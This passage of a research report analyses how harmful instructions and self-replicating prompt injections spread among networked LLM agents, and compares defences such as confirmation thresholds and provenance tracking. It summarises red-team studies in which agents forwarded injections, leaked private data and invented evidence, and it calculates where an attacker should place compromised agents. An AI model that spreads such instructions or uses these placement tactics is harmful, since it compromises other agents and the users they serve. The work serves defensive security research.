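Communities could change the answer. Suppose 10,000 agents work in 100 separate teams of 100, and that a team changes its word once 16% of its members are committed. An attacker with 160 committed agents could change ten teams by putting 16 in each, but none by putting one or two in every team. Filling one team and putting the rest in another would affect only those two. None of these placements would overturn the word across the whole population, so by Passaro and colleagues' measure they would all fail. (Real teams of this size would be less predictable, because *Group size effects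 and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* found that chance plays a larger part in small populations.)

Some evidence suggests that a local change could last. *Topological aspects of the multi-language phases of the Naming Game* (2016) reports that communities of simple agents tend to keep their own words for a long time if they are isolated enough. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 live language-model agents play the Naming Game on eight networks. Every agent had exactly three contacts, so there were no hubs. The more centralised or clustered networks consistently kept more rival words. Such persistence helps an attacker who needs only one team, but makes it harder to spread a word from that team to the rest.

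The closest test of position in a network with communities uses simple agents. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, ran the naming game on a friendship network of 1,127 students. One word remained at the end of 10% of runs, two at the end of 35% and three at the end of 55%, and the words followed divisions by school and race. Lu and colleagues then started from a state with three words and added committed agents who promoted one of them.

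About 1% of students were enough to bring everyone to that word eventually, if they were the students with the most friends. In a comparison with 35 committed agents, choosing the best-connected students worked fastest. Students just outside the community that already used the word came second, followed by students who linked different parts of the network, and then students chosen at random.

This suggests that reach can matter more than staying close to one community, but it isn't a clean test. The best-connected students differed in both their number of friends and their position, and one community already used the promoted word before the committed agents arrived. A compromised team would usually start with no other agents following its instruction. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) introduces a simulation framework that lets researchers set both the share and the placement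 of persistent language-model agents, so they could compare clustered and dispersed agents with the same number of contacts.

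## Messages that need only one exposure

In the naming game, agents need repeated encounters with a new word before they switch to it. But one exposure was often enough for Hu and Qu's models, and for Baumann and Starnini's agents when they had few contacts and saw the gun post. If agents respond to a harmful instruction this way, it can spread without several compromised agents repeating it to the same agent. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each seen agents act on an instruction from one source and copy or forward it. None tested whether a second source would have made the agents more likely to adopt it.

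### How neighbouring seeds waste exposures

Suppose there are two teams of five agents. Each agent is linked only to its four teammates and adopts the instruction the first time one of them sends it. An attacker compromises two agents. Each sends the instruction to its four teammates, so the two send eight messages in total, whether they are on the same team or on different teams.

If both seeds are in the same team, they send two of the eight messages to each other. The other six go to their three teammates, who each receive two messages when one is enough to make them adopt, so there are only three new adopters. With one seed in each team, the eight messages reach eight different agents, who all adopt.

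The next table shows the average number of new adopters from these eight messages if each succeeds only some of the time, independently of the others.

| Chance that one message succeeds | Both seeds in one team | One seed in each team |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A second message to the same teammate is less wasteful when messages rarely succeed, because the first has usually failed. At a 10% success rate, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the two messages that the seeds send each other.

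In a connected network where one exposure is always enough, the placement of the seeds affects only how fast the instruction spreads. On a ring of 1,000 agents with two contacts on either side, two adjacent seeds take 250 rounds to convert the rest, and two seeds on opposite sides take 125. If an operator shut the ring down after 100 rounds, there would be 402 adopters in the first case and 802 in the second.

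### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, studied ideas and instructions that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. They first tested this in a team of six coding agents with a shared project. They compromised one agent, which could only send messages to the others. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

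Harmless ideas spread in teams running almost any of the models. One harmful idea spread in teams running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not in teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. An agent in these teams could receive the idea from both the compromised agent and agents that had already adopted it, so the results don't show how many sources an agent needed to hear it from before adopting it.

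In a second version, the compromised agent could reach only one colleague, who could reach the other four. Far fewer agents adopted the idea, mostly because it failed to get past that colleague. This could be because agents need to hear an idea from more than one source, since the other four could at first hear it only from that colleague. It could also be because Papadopoulos and colleagues had selected their messages for success in the fully connected team, or because a convert is less persuasive than the original agent.

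In their other set-up, the researchers did control the number of sources. A carrier exchanged messages with one agent that had not yet seen the instruction. The researchers then wiped both agents' chat histories, so the new agent kept the instruction only if it had saved it to a file. Newly compromised agents then met fresh agents, and in some tests this chain ran for as many as ten hops.

When the instruction was to carry out a particular action, the original compromised agent converted the agent it met 61% of the time. Converts succeeded about 50% of the time (a new calculation from the published breakdown), and this rate stayed almost constant at each hop. Converts failed more often partly because they didn't always pass the instruction on. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file, rather than in the standing instructions loaded at every start, succeeded only 17% of the time. Preventing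 agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow the spread considerably.

At this rate, a single line of ten agents would carry the instruction to the end only about once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers reached ten hops by starting each new round of meetings from the agents converted in the previous one. The spread can still grow if every carrier meets more than two new agents, because each then creates more than one new carrier on average.

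The chains show that one contact can be enough, but no agent met two carriers, so they don't show whether a second contact would add anything. One exposure worked 61% of the time on average, so concentrating the compromised agents fails the first-step test, as it always does when one exposure works more than half the time. That average covers only messages the researchers had selected for spreading well, and other messages may spread less well.

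When the researchers tried to spread opinions instead of actions, the content often changed as agents passed it on. In some chains, agents kept passing on messages at the same rate while the original idea became diluted or turned into a different one. This gives an attacker who wants a specific effect a further reason to spread the compromised agents across communities, because more agents would then receive the instruction within a hop or two of its source.

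### Which agents resisted, and what a warning did

Newer and more capable models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 had resisted the harmful idea in the coding team, but in the chains it was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its standing instructions were blank. All these models now have successors.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread nothing because the agent that was supposed to be compromised deleted the planted instruction and warned the agent it met. The chains therefore provide little evidence of how a Sonnet 4.6 agent would respond if several contacts running another model repeated the instruction to it.

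Agents with no task and no defined role were the most susceptible. A task protected agents mainly because carriers worked on their project files instead of passing the instruction on. Agents also trusted messages less when told they were on a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a simulated social network where the instruction had to travel in public posts, and their usual methods failed to make it spread. Unrelated posts drew attention away from it, and the agents' reposts were weaker than the original. A single post is a weak exposure, so several carriers posting to the same readers might succeed here, but nobody has tested that.

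The most effective defence was a paragraph in the agent's standing instructions that warned about ideas that spread themselves. It cut adoption to almost zero and kept working even when the researchers searched for messages that would get past it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the agent carrying the instruction to delete it.

Warning only some agents may not stop the instruction from spreading. If every carrier meets ten agents and converts half of those without a warning, the warning must cover more than 80% of agents, chosen at random, for each carrier to create fewer than one new carrier on average. The figure may be lower, since warned agents also cure carriers. In the chains, each warned agent met just one carrier. Such an agent could find the instruction harder to resist in a team where four colleagues already followed it.

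### Self-copying instructions at OpenAI

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. A prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, such as an email, which the agent treats as an instruction. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found injections that made an agent carry out an unwanted task and also copy the injection into its own emails or files, where another agent might read it.

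OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls in training and evaluation, and said it published the finding because this type of attack was new. The vulnerable agents ran on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in one test, on GPT-5.5. According to Cross, the published examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents passing it along. They show that f(1) is above zero for some agents, but not that it is high enough for the spread to sustain itself. In the GPT-5.5 test, the agent read a series of messages before it copied anything, but these were successive steps of one attack, so they do not show reinforcement from different contacts.

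OpenAI already used GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), it has now made self-copying one of the attacker's goals so that future models encounter such injections during training, which it predicts will make them more robust. Some commentators cited by Cross doubt that training will be enough and want companies to limit which agents can send messages or change files.

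### A live network at Microsoft

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 live agents. Each agent acted for a person, and the agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. They posted in forums, exchanged private messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. Many had weeks of history together, so they resembled deployed agents more closely than agents created for a single experiment would.

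In one attack, the researchers sent a message to a single agent in a test group of six. The message reached all six in turn, and each agent disclosed private data, chose the next recipient and forwarded the instruction. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

The six agents each acted after hearing from one contact, which is good evidence that a single exposure can be enough. If one message worked only half the time, six successes in a row would happen once in 64 attempts. But the account describes one successful run and doesn't include the number of failed runs. The six agents may also have had similar weaknesses, which would make them weaker evidence than six independent tests. In a later post, Microsoft wrote that single malicious messages had spread even among frontier models like GPT-5.

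An attacker could also use an agent without revealing the purpose to it. The researchers gave one agent an innocent-looking reason to question a second agent about that second agent's user. The first agent wrote its own, friendlier request, which contained nothing that pointed to the attacker. It obtained sensitive personal details over five messages and reported them back. One contact was again enough at each step, though the chain had only one intermediary. Because the intermediary had reworded the request, a search for copies of the original message would have missed it.

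In another attack, the researchers exploited the way agents check one another's claims. They registered three false identities, which contacted the same agent about the same invented matter. Each named the other two as people who could confirm it, so when the agent tried to verify the story, it reached the attacker again. Some agents refused, one of them writing that "a chorus is not a credential", but many complied.

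Here all three seeds targeted one agent, but Microsoft Research did not compare three identities with one. The attack may have worked because the identities confirmed one another, or one identity may have been enough, as it was for the six agents that forwarded a message. If new identities are this easy to register, the attacker may not have to choose between concentrating the seeds and dispersing them.

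A false accusation on the public forum is even harder to classify. The researchers got one agent to post it and prompted a few others to support it. 42 agents eventually wrote 299 comments, and some invented evidence of their own. Agents that joined late could see many others agreeing, which may have influenced them. But posts with more votes and comments were also more visible, so the accusation would have reached more agents and could have spread even if each needed only one exposure.

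A few agents became cautious without being specifically told to look out for attacks. One kept posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the most popular posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Caution had also spread through the network, but Microsoft Research does not report how much it reduced the spread of attacks, or how many warnings an agent had to see before it became more careful.

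### When a defence creates reinforcement

A defence that makes agents less likely to act on a single message can turn a simple contagion into a complex one if it is much less effective against two contacts than against one. The table compares two hypothetical defences, using the earlier example of two teams of five. The last two columns give the average number of new adopters in the first step.

| Agents | Adoption after one contact | Adoption after two contacts | Both seeds in one team | One seed in each team |
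|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 84% | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Each message rarely succeeds | 5% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| One message rarely succeeds, but a second is convincing | 5% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The first defence makes each message less effective, no matter who else has sent it. The attacker still does better by dispersing the seeds, as with no defence. The second defence makes agents suspicious of an instruction until another contact repeats it, and the attacker then does best by putting both seeds in one team. It still helps, because the attacker's best result falls from 4.8 new adopters to 1.5. But someone who tested it by compromising one agent at a time would find 0.2 new adopters per seed, the same as for the first defence, and might conclude that the two are equally good.

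More generally, suppose a defence divides f(1) by a and f(2) by b. Concentration then wins the first step if

a/b > 2f(1)/f(2).

With the figures in the first row, the right-hand side is 1.43. If each message initially had only a 10% independent chance of succeeding, it would fall to 1.05. So when agents are already fairly resistant, a defence that is only slightly worse against two contacts than against one is enough to reverse the best placement.

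A rule that requires confirmation from several agents makes each agent wait for more than one exposure by design, but an ordinary prompt may have the same effect. Banerjee and Moghaddas told their agents to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, and the agents mostly waited for several endorsements. Hu and Qu gave their models no such instruction, and the models responded to one named speaker almost as much as to six.

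Other defences probably leave the contagion simple. If carriers sometimes fail to pass an instruction on, each one fails independently, so concentrating them gives no special advantage. Training a model to ignore instructions in its emails should also work about as well against the second email as the first. Microsoft Research recommends that agents not accept a claim merely because several peers repeat it, and following that advice would lower f(2) directly.

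The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested could belong to either group. An agent that has learned to recognise self-spreading instructions may refuse them no matter how many contacts repeat them. But if it mainly distrusts unusual requests, it may become less wary once several contacts treat the request as normal. Repeating the chain experiment with two or three carriers for each warned agent would distinguish these possibilities.

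## Rules that require confirmation from several agents

A developer can set the threshold deliberately by letting an agent act on a relayed instruction only after r of its contacts have confirmed it. Suppose each contact would confirm a bad instruction 5% of the time, independently of the others. With r = 3, the chance that three given contacts all confirm it is 1 in 8,000 (0.05³), and one or two compromised contacts cannot make the agent act on it by themselves.

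Most of this protection disappears if the contacts can fail together. Suppose a single cause corrupts all three in 1% of cases, and the rest of each contact's 5% risk is still independent. All three then confirm a bad instruction about 1% of the time, which is 80 times as often as if their failures were fully independent (this report's calculation). Asking for five or ten confirmations doesn't help, because the shared cause corrupts those too. *AgentCity* (2026) describes one such cause. If agents that check one another's work all run on one company's model, an attacker who compromises that model compromises every check at once. The paper therefore recommends using models from several providers.

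Shared causes can be hard to spot. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) examines three records of a software package's origin: the package registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a statement in the code repository. GitHub produces the second and hosts the third, so an attacker who takes over one repository can forge both, even though the records look independent. Many decisions have no second witness. The same paper estimates that at most 15% of payment actions have several candidate witnesses.

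A rule that counts agents also depends on those agents belonging to different parties. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. Anyone who can register three agents can meet a threshold of three, as Microsoft Research's false identities did when they vouched for one another.

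### Twenty compromised agents among 1,000

Suppose 1,000 agents work in 20 teams of 50. Each agent hears ten randomly chosen teammates and nobody from other teams, and it acts once three of the ten have confirmed an instruction. An attacker controls 20 agents. (All the figures in this example are new calculations.)

If the attacker has one agent in each team, nobody hears more than one of them, so nobody adopts. If all 20 are in one team, each of the other 30 members draws ten contacts from 49 teammates, 20 of whom are compromised. The chance of hearing fewer than three compromised agents is

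[C(29, 10) + 20·C(29, 9) + 190·C(29, 8)] / C(49, 10) = 0.126,

which leaves an 87% chance of hearing at least three. About 26 of the 30 adopt in the first round. The other four then have at least seven carriers among their ten contacts, so they adopt as well. The cascade stops there because no other team hears this one.

Concentration therefore beats full dispersal, by 50 carriers to 20, but the attacker has better options than either.

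| Placement of the 20 compromised agents | Average number of carriers at the end |
|---|---|
| One in each of 20 teams | 20 |
| Four in each of five teams | 140 |
| Five in each of four teams | 174 |
| Ten in each of two teams | 100 |
| All 20 in one team | 50 |

Five compromised agents take over a team about 86% of the time, so placing all 20 compromised agents in one team wastes most of them. Putting five in each of four teams does at least as well as any other division.

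Raising r, the number of contacts who must confirm an instruction, makes a takeover harder, but the increase has to be large. With r = 5 and all 20 compromised agents in one team, about 11 of the other members adopt the instruction in the first round and the rest soon follow. With r = 8, no other member adopts it in about 81% of cases. But an honest instruction would then also need confirmation from eight of an agent's ten contacts, which may be more than most useful instructions get.

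A rule could also require confirmation from three different teams. Suppose each agent hears ten random agents from outside its own team. If all 20 compromised agents are in one team, they count as a single confirmation and convert nobody. If there is one in each team, an honest agent has a 0.075% chance of hearing three of them, which gives an average of 0.7 new adopters across the network. Under this rule, the instruction therefore spreads slightly further when the compromised agents are dispersed than when they are concentrated.

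The difference is much larger with 60 compromised agents. If they fill one team and the remaining ten sit in a second, they still convert nobody, because no agent can hear from compromised agents in three teams. If three sit in every team, about 15 agents adopt the instruction in the first round, and it then usually spreads to nearly all 1,000. Under the earlier rule, with no links between teams, the same 60 agents could reach about 520 on average when placed five to a team. The new rule therefore protects against attackers who take over a whole team, but the links it needs allow attackers spread thinly across teams to reach nearly the entire network.

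### Enough links to vote, few enough to contain errors

An agent with more contacts can collect more opinions before it acts, but more agents can also pass errors to it. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can have enough links for reliable votes without so many that errors multiply.

The reliability calculation assumes that an agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its contacts. If each answer is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, the agent needs 16 contacts for the vote to be right 90% of the time.

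For errors, let τ be the average number of exposures that a carrier causes along each link before somebody corrects it, and let q be the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error. If every agent has k contacts, each early carrier creates about qτk new ones, so the error tends to die out if

k < 1/(qτ).

Niu and colleagues illustrate this with 32 agents and τ = 0.12. If q is 1/6, the limit is 50 contacts per agent, more than any agent in the network can have, so errors don't constrain the network. If q is 1/3, the limit is 25, and networks with 16 to 24 contacts per agent meet both requirements. If q is 2/3, an agent can have at most 12 contacts, which is too few for a reliable vote. They prove that no arrangement of the links can meet both requirements in such a case.

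The conflict depends on each added link bringing more exposures. If a carrier has a fixed budget of b exposures to divide among its contacts, each early carrier creates qb new carriers, however many links there are. Niu and colleagues also simulated the 32 agents with q = 2/3 and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven became carriers. With fixed exposure per link, outbreaks occurred in 27% of runs when each agent had 16 contacts and in 58% when each had 30. With a fixed budget, the rate stayed between 16% and 28% across all the networks tested. An operator who wants well-connected agents might therefore cap the total each one can send.

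In this model, one exposure can be enough to pass on the error, and the vote is a separate process. If agents also applied the majority rule to the false claim, an agent with 16 contacts that started with the right answer would keep that answer until nine of its contacts repeated the error. The main danger would then be having several carriers among an agent's contacts.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six agents running on the model grok-4.3. They gave the agents 36 invented problems, each with two possible answers, made one agent assert the wrong answer, and varied the number of contacts.

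| Contacts per agent | Average number of agents converted directly | Share of exposed agents converted | Average share of the other five converted in the end (12 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% | 33% |

Extra links did more damage only because they exposed more agents to the false report. The share of exposed agents that accepted it stayed at 33% because of the experiment's design. The false report was labelled 80% reliable, while the labels on the agents' private information ranged from 74% to 90%. Two of the six private labels were below 80%, and in all 420 decisions the model followed the source with the higher label. The experiment therefore tests how exposures add up, but it doesn't measure how easily grok-4.3 is misled. Each agent also decided only once, when the false report first reached it, so later exposures could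 not reinforce the first.

### Weighting agents by trust or confidence

A rule can also give some contacts more say than others. In the averaging model that Abedini and colleagues use, an agent's new belief is

γ × its first belief + (1 − γ)α × its current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × the weighted average of its contacts' beliefs.

Here γ measures how strongly the agent holds on to its first belief, and α measures how much weight it gives its current belief compared with its contacts' beliefs. The weights on the contacts add up to 1.

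Suppose γ = 0.2, α = 0.5, and three of an agent's ten equally trusted contacts insist on a claim that everyone else rejects. The agent's belief rises from 0 to 0.12 in one round. If it trusts those three a quarter as much as the others, its belief rises only to 0.04 (again a new calculation). In this model, two compromised contacts raise an agent's belief exactly twice as much as one does, so the first-step test is a tie and sharing contacts gives the attacker no special advantage.

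Three defences follow from the model: more honest agents, more stubborn ones, or less trust in likely attackers. Abedini and colleagues note that adding agents is expensive and that stubborn agents find it hard to agree. They therefore propose lowering trust in suspected attackers as the discussion goes on. They report that this greatly reduced the attackers' success while the agents still cooperated well. They also report that it worked against attackers that adapted to it, if the model's settings were right.

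The attackers have no map of the network, so they can't choose their positions in it. An attacker who compromises most of a team might be harder to defend against. If agents judge one another partly by agreement, the compromised majority would look trustworthy and the honest members would look like outliers.

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of this problem for decades under the name *Byzantine fault tolerance*, which means reaching agreement when some participants may behave in any way at all. Classical methods work if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Agreement across all 1,000 agents could therefore tolerate up to 333 faulty ones, but agreement inside one team of 50 could tolerate only 16. Placement matters here too, because the 20 compromised agents in the earlier example could defeat the method if they were all in one team, but are far too few to defeat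 it across the network.

The classical guarantee also assumes a fixed and known number of faulty participants. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this number can grow while an infection spreads. Language-model agents may not reach agreement even when it stays fixed. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Anand and Pappas in which such agents failed to converge in settings where the classical theory guarantees convergence.

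Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested a method that weights agents by confidence. Each agent adopts a contact's answer if that contact is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version the agents state their confidence, and in the other a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity. In each test, six of the seven agents were "faulty", meaning they ran on a weaker model.

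| Network | Agents right at the end, internal confidence | Agents right before and after, stated confidence, safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 100% | 26% → 30% |
| Star with the strong agent at the centre | 100% | 21% → 43% |
| Tree | 57% | 20% → 9% |
| Chain | 43% | 31% → 31% |
| Star with a weak agent at the centre | 29% | 17% → 4% |

In the version with internal confidence, only the strong agent (14% of the group) was right at the start. The group's chosen answer was right every time on every network, but on some networks most individual agents still held a wrong answer. If agents act on their own answers, a correct group decision won't stop those with wrong answers from acting on them. In the version with stated confidence, the exchange sometimes made things worse, because wrong agents could be more confident than right ones.

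These results are weak evidence about how the rules would handle an actual attack. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, and chose them because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. Their weak agents made honest mistakes and didn't coordinate. A compromised agent could claim full confidence. The internal measure would be harder to fake, but it requires access to the internals of every model, which another company is unlikely to provide for its agent.

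### Counting sources instead of agents

*Provenance tracking* records where each message came from, so a rule can count original sources instead of the agents that repeat them. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) defines a strict version, in which two items count as independent only if each has at least one recognised original source and the two share none.

The records are necessary because the messages may not show whether they are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two agreeing reports, each with a 70% chance of being right. The claim is 84% likely to be true if the reports are independent, but 70% likely if the second copies the first. The aggregator receives the same two reports in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can give the right probability both times.

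Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated a fictional company's revenue from short memos. One method combined the estimates as if they were independent, while the other accounted for which memo each came from. Each produced a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time.

| Reports and memos | Treated as independent | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report on 1 memo | 94% | 94% |
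| 16 reports on 1 memo | 40% | 86% |
| 32 reports on 1 memo | 26% | at least 85% |
| 16 reports on 16 memos | 93% | 93% |

The simple method worked just as well when every report had its own memo, so the number of reports was not in itself the problem.

Even a fresh reading of the same memo adds little, because agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the share of a report's error variance that all the reports have in common, m reports are worth

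m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. Bara's estimates imply that ρ is about 0.81. Three reports on one memo are then worth 1.1 independent reports, and 32 are worth 1.2 (a new calculation). An agent that waits for three confirmations of this kind has learned hardly more than it would have from the first.

Removing messages that look alike is a poor substitute for tracing where each message came from. Bara grouped reports by similarity of wording and found that a change in style changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of original memos changed it by only 0.04. An attacker could evade such a filter by having each compromised agent rephrase the instruction, and the filter may remove reports from honest agents that checked a fact separately but described it in nearly the same words.

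Rephrasing can also make a falsehood more convincing. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. The small model phi4 called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three identical ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figures were 11% and 59%, and it accepted every claim after three reports with different wording. An attacker with three sources would do better to aim them all at one Gemini agent, for 0.59 expected acceptances, than to aim each at a different agent, for 0.33. With phi4 the choice would make almost no difference (0.96 against 0.99).

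In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro took account of a note that all the reports were reprints of one story, but two small models ignored it. Telling an agent where reports came from may therefore not be enough, and it's probably safer to have ordinary software count the independent confirmations. Adding reviewers may not solve the problem either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

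Provenance tracking can also fail. Bara notes that participants may hide or falsify where their information came from, and that sources may have connections the record doesn't show. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim, so a false label can influence agents directly. Signatures can prove who sent a message, but not that its content is true. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes agents that signed their messages and confirmed one another's belief that a scorer would read the record of their work. That belief was false and came from one untested document.

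Provenance records can also be incomplete. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compared provenance traces with a grader that judged what each stored sentence asserted. The two agreed on every item written by Qwen agents. With Llama agents, the traces missed 1,524 false assertions and flagged 120 items that asserted nothing false. Such errors can occur when an agent repeats a falsehood without naming its source, or mentions a false source without endorsing it. In *GraphEcho* (2026), agents using a method that tracked provenance were more accurate on artificial data and less likely to revisit the same evidence, but they found fewer of the relevant sources and did worse on real scientific claims.

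*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a defence that labels every item in an agent's memory by the channel through which it arrived, not by any origin stated in the message. The label survives rewriting, so an agent's summary of an untrusted web page remains untrusted. Before an untrusted item can trigger a payment or another consequential action, two independent trusted parties, such as an internal register and a bank, must confirm the item, or the user must approve that exact action. Across eight models, attacks that disguised the origin of a planted memory succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and never with this one.

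Louck tested single agents and left out attacks through memory shared by several agents, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a network. An attack can still succeed if it compromises two of the trusted parties, or the labelling. Requiring more confirmations makes this harder but sends more honest actions to a person for approval. When three parties could vouch for an action, the system approved it automatically if the rule required three confirmations, but had to ask the user if the rule required four. When Louck removed the confirmation route, attacks still failed every time, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% because the agents could no longer act on legitimate outside information.
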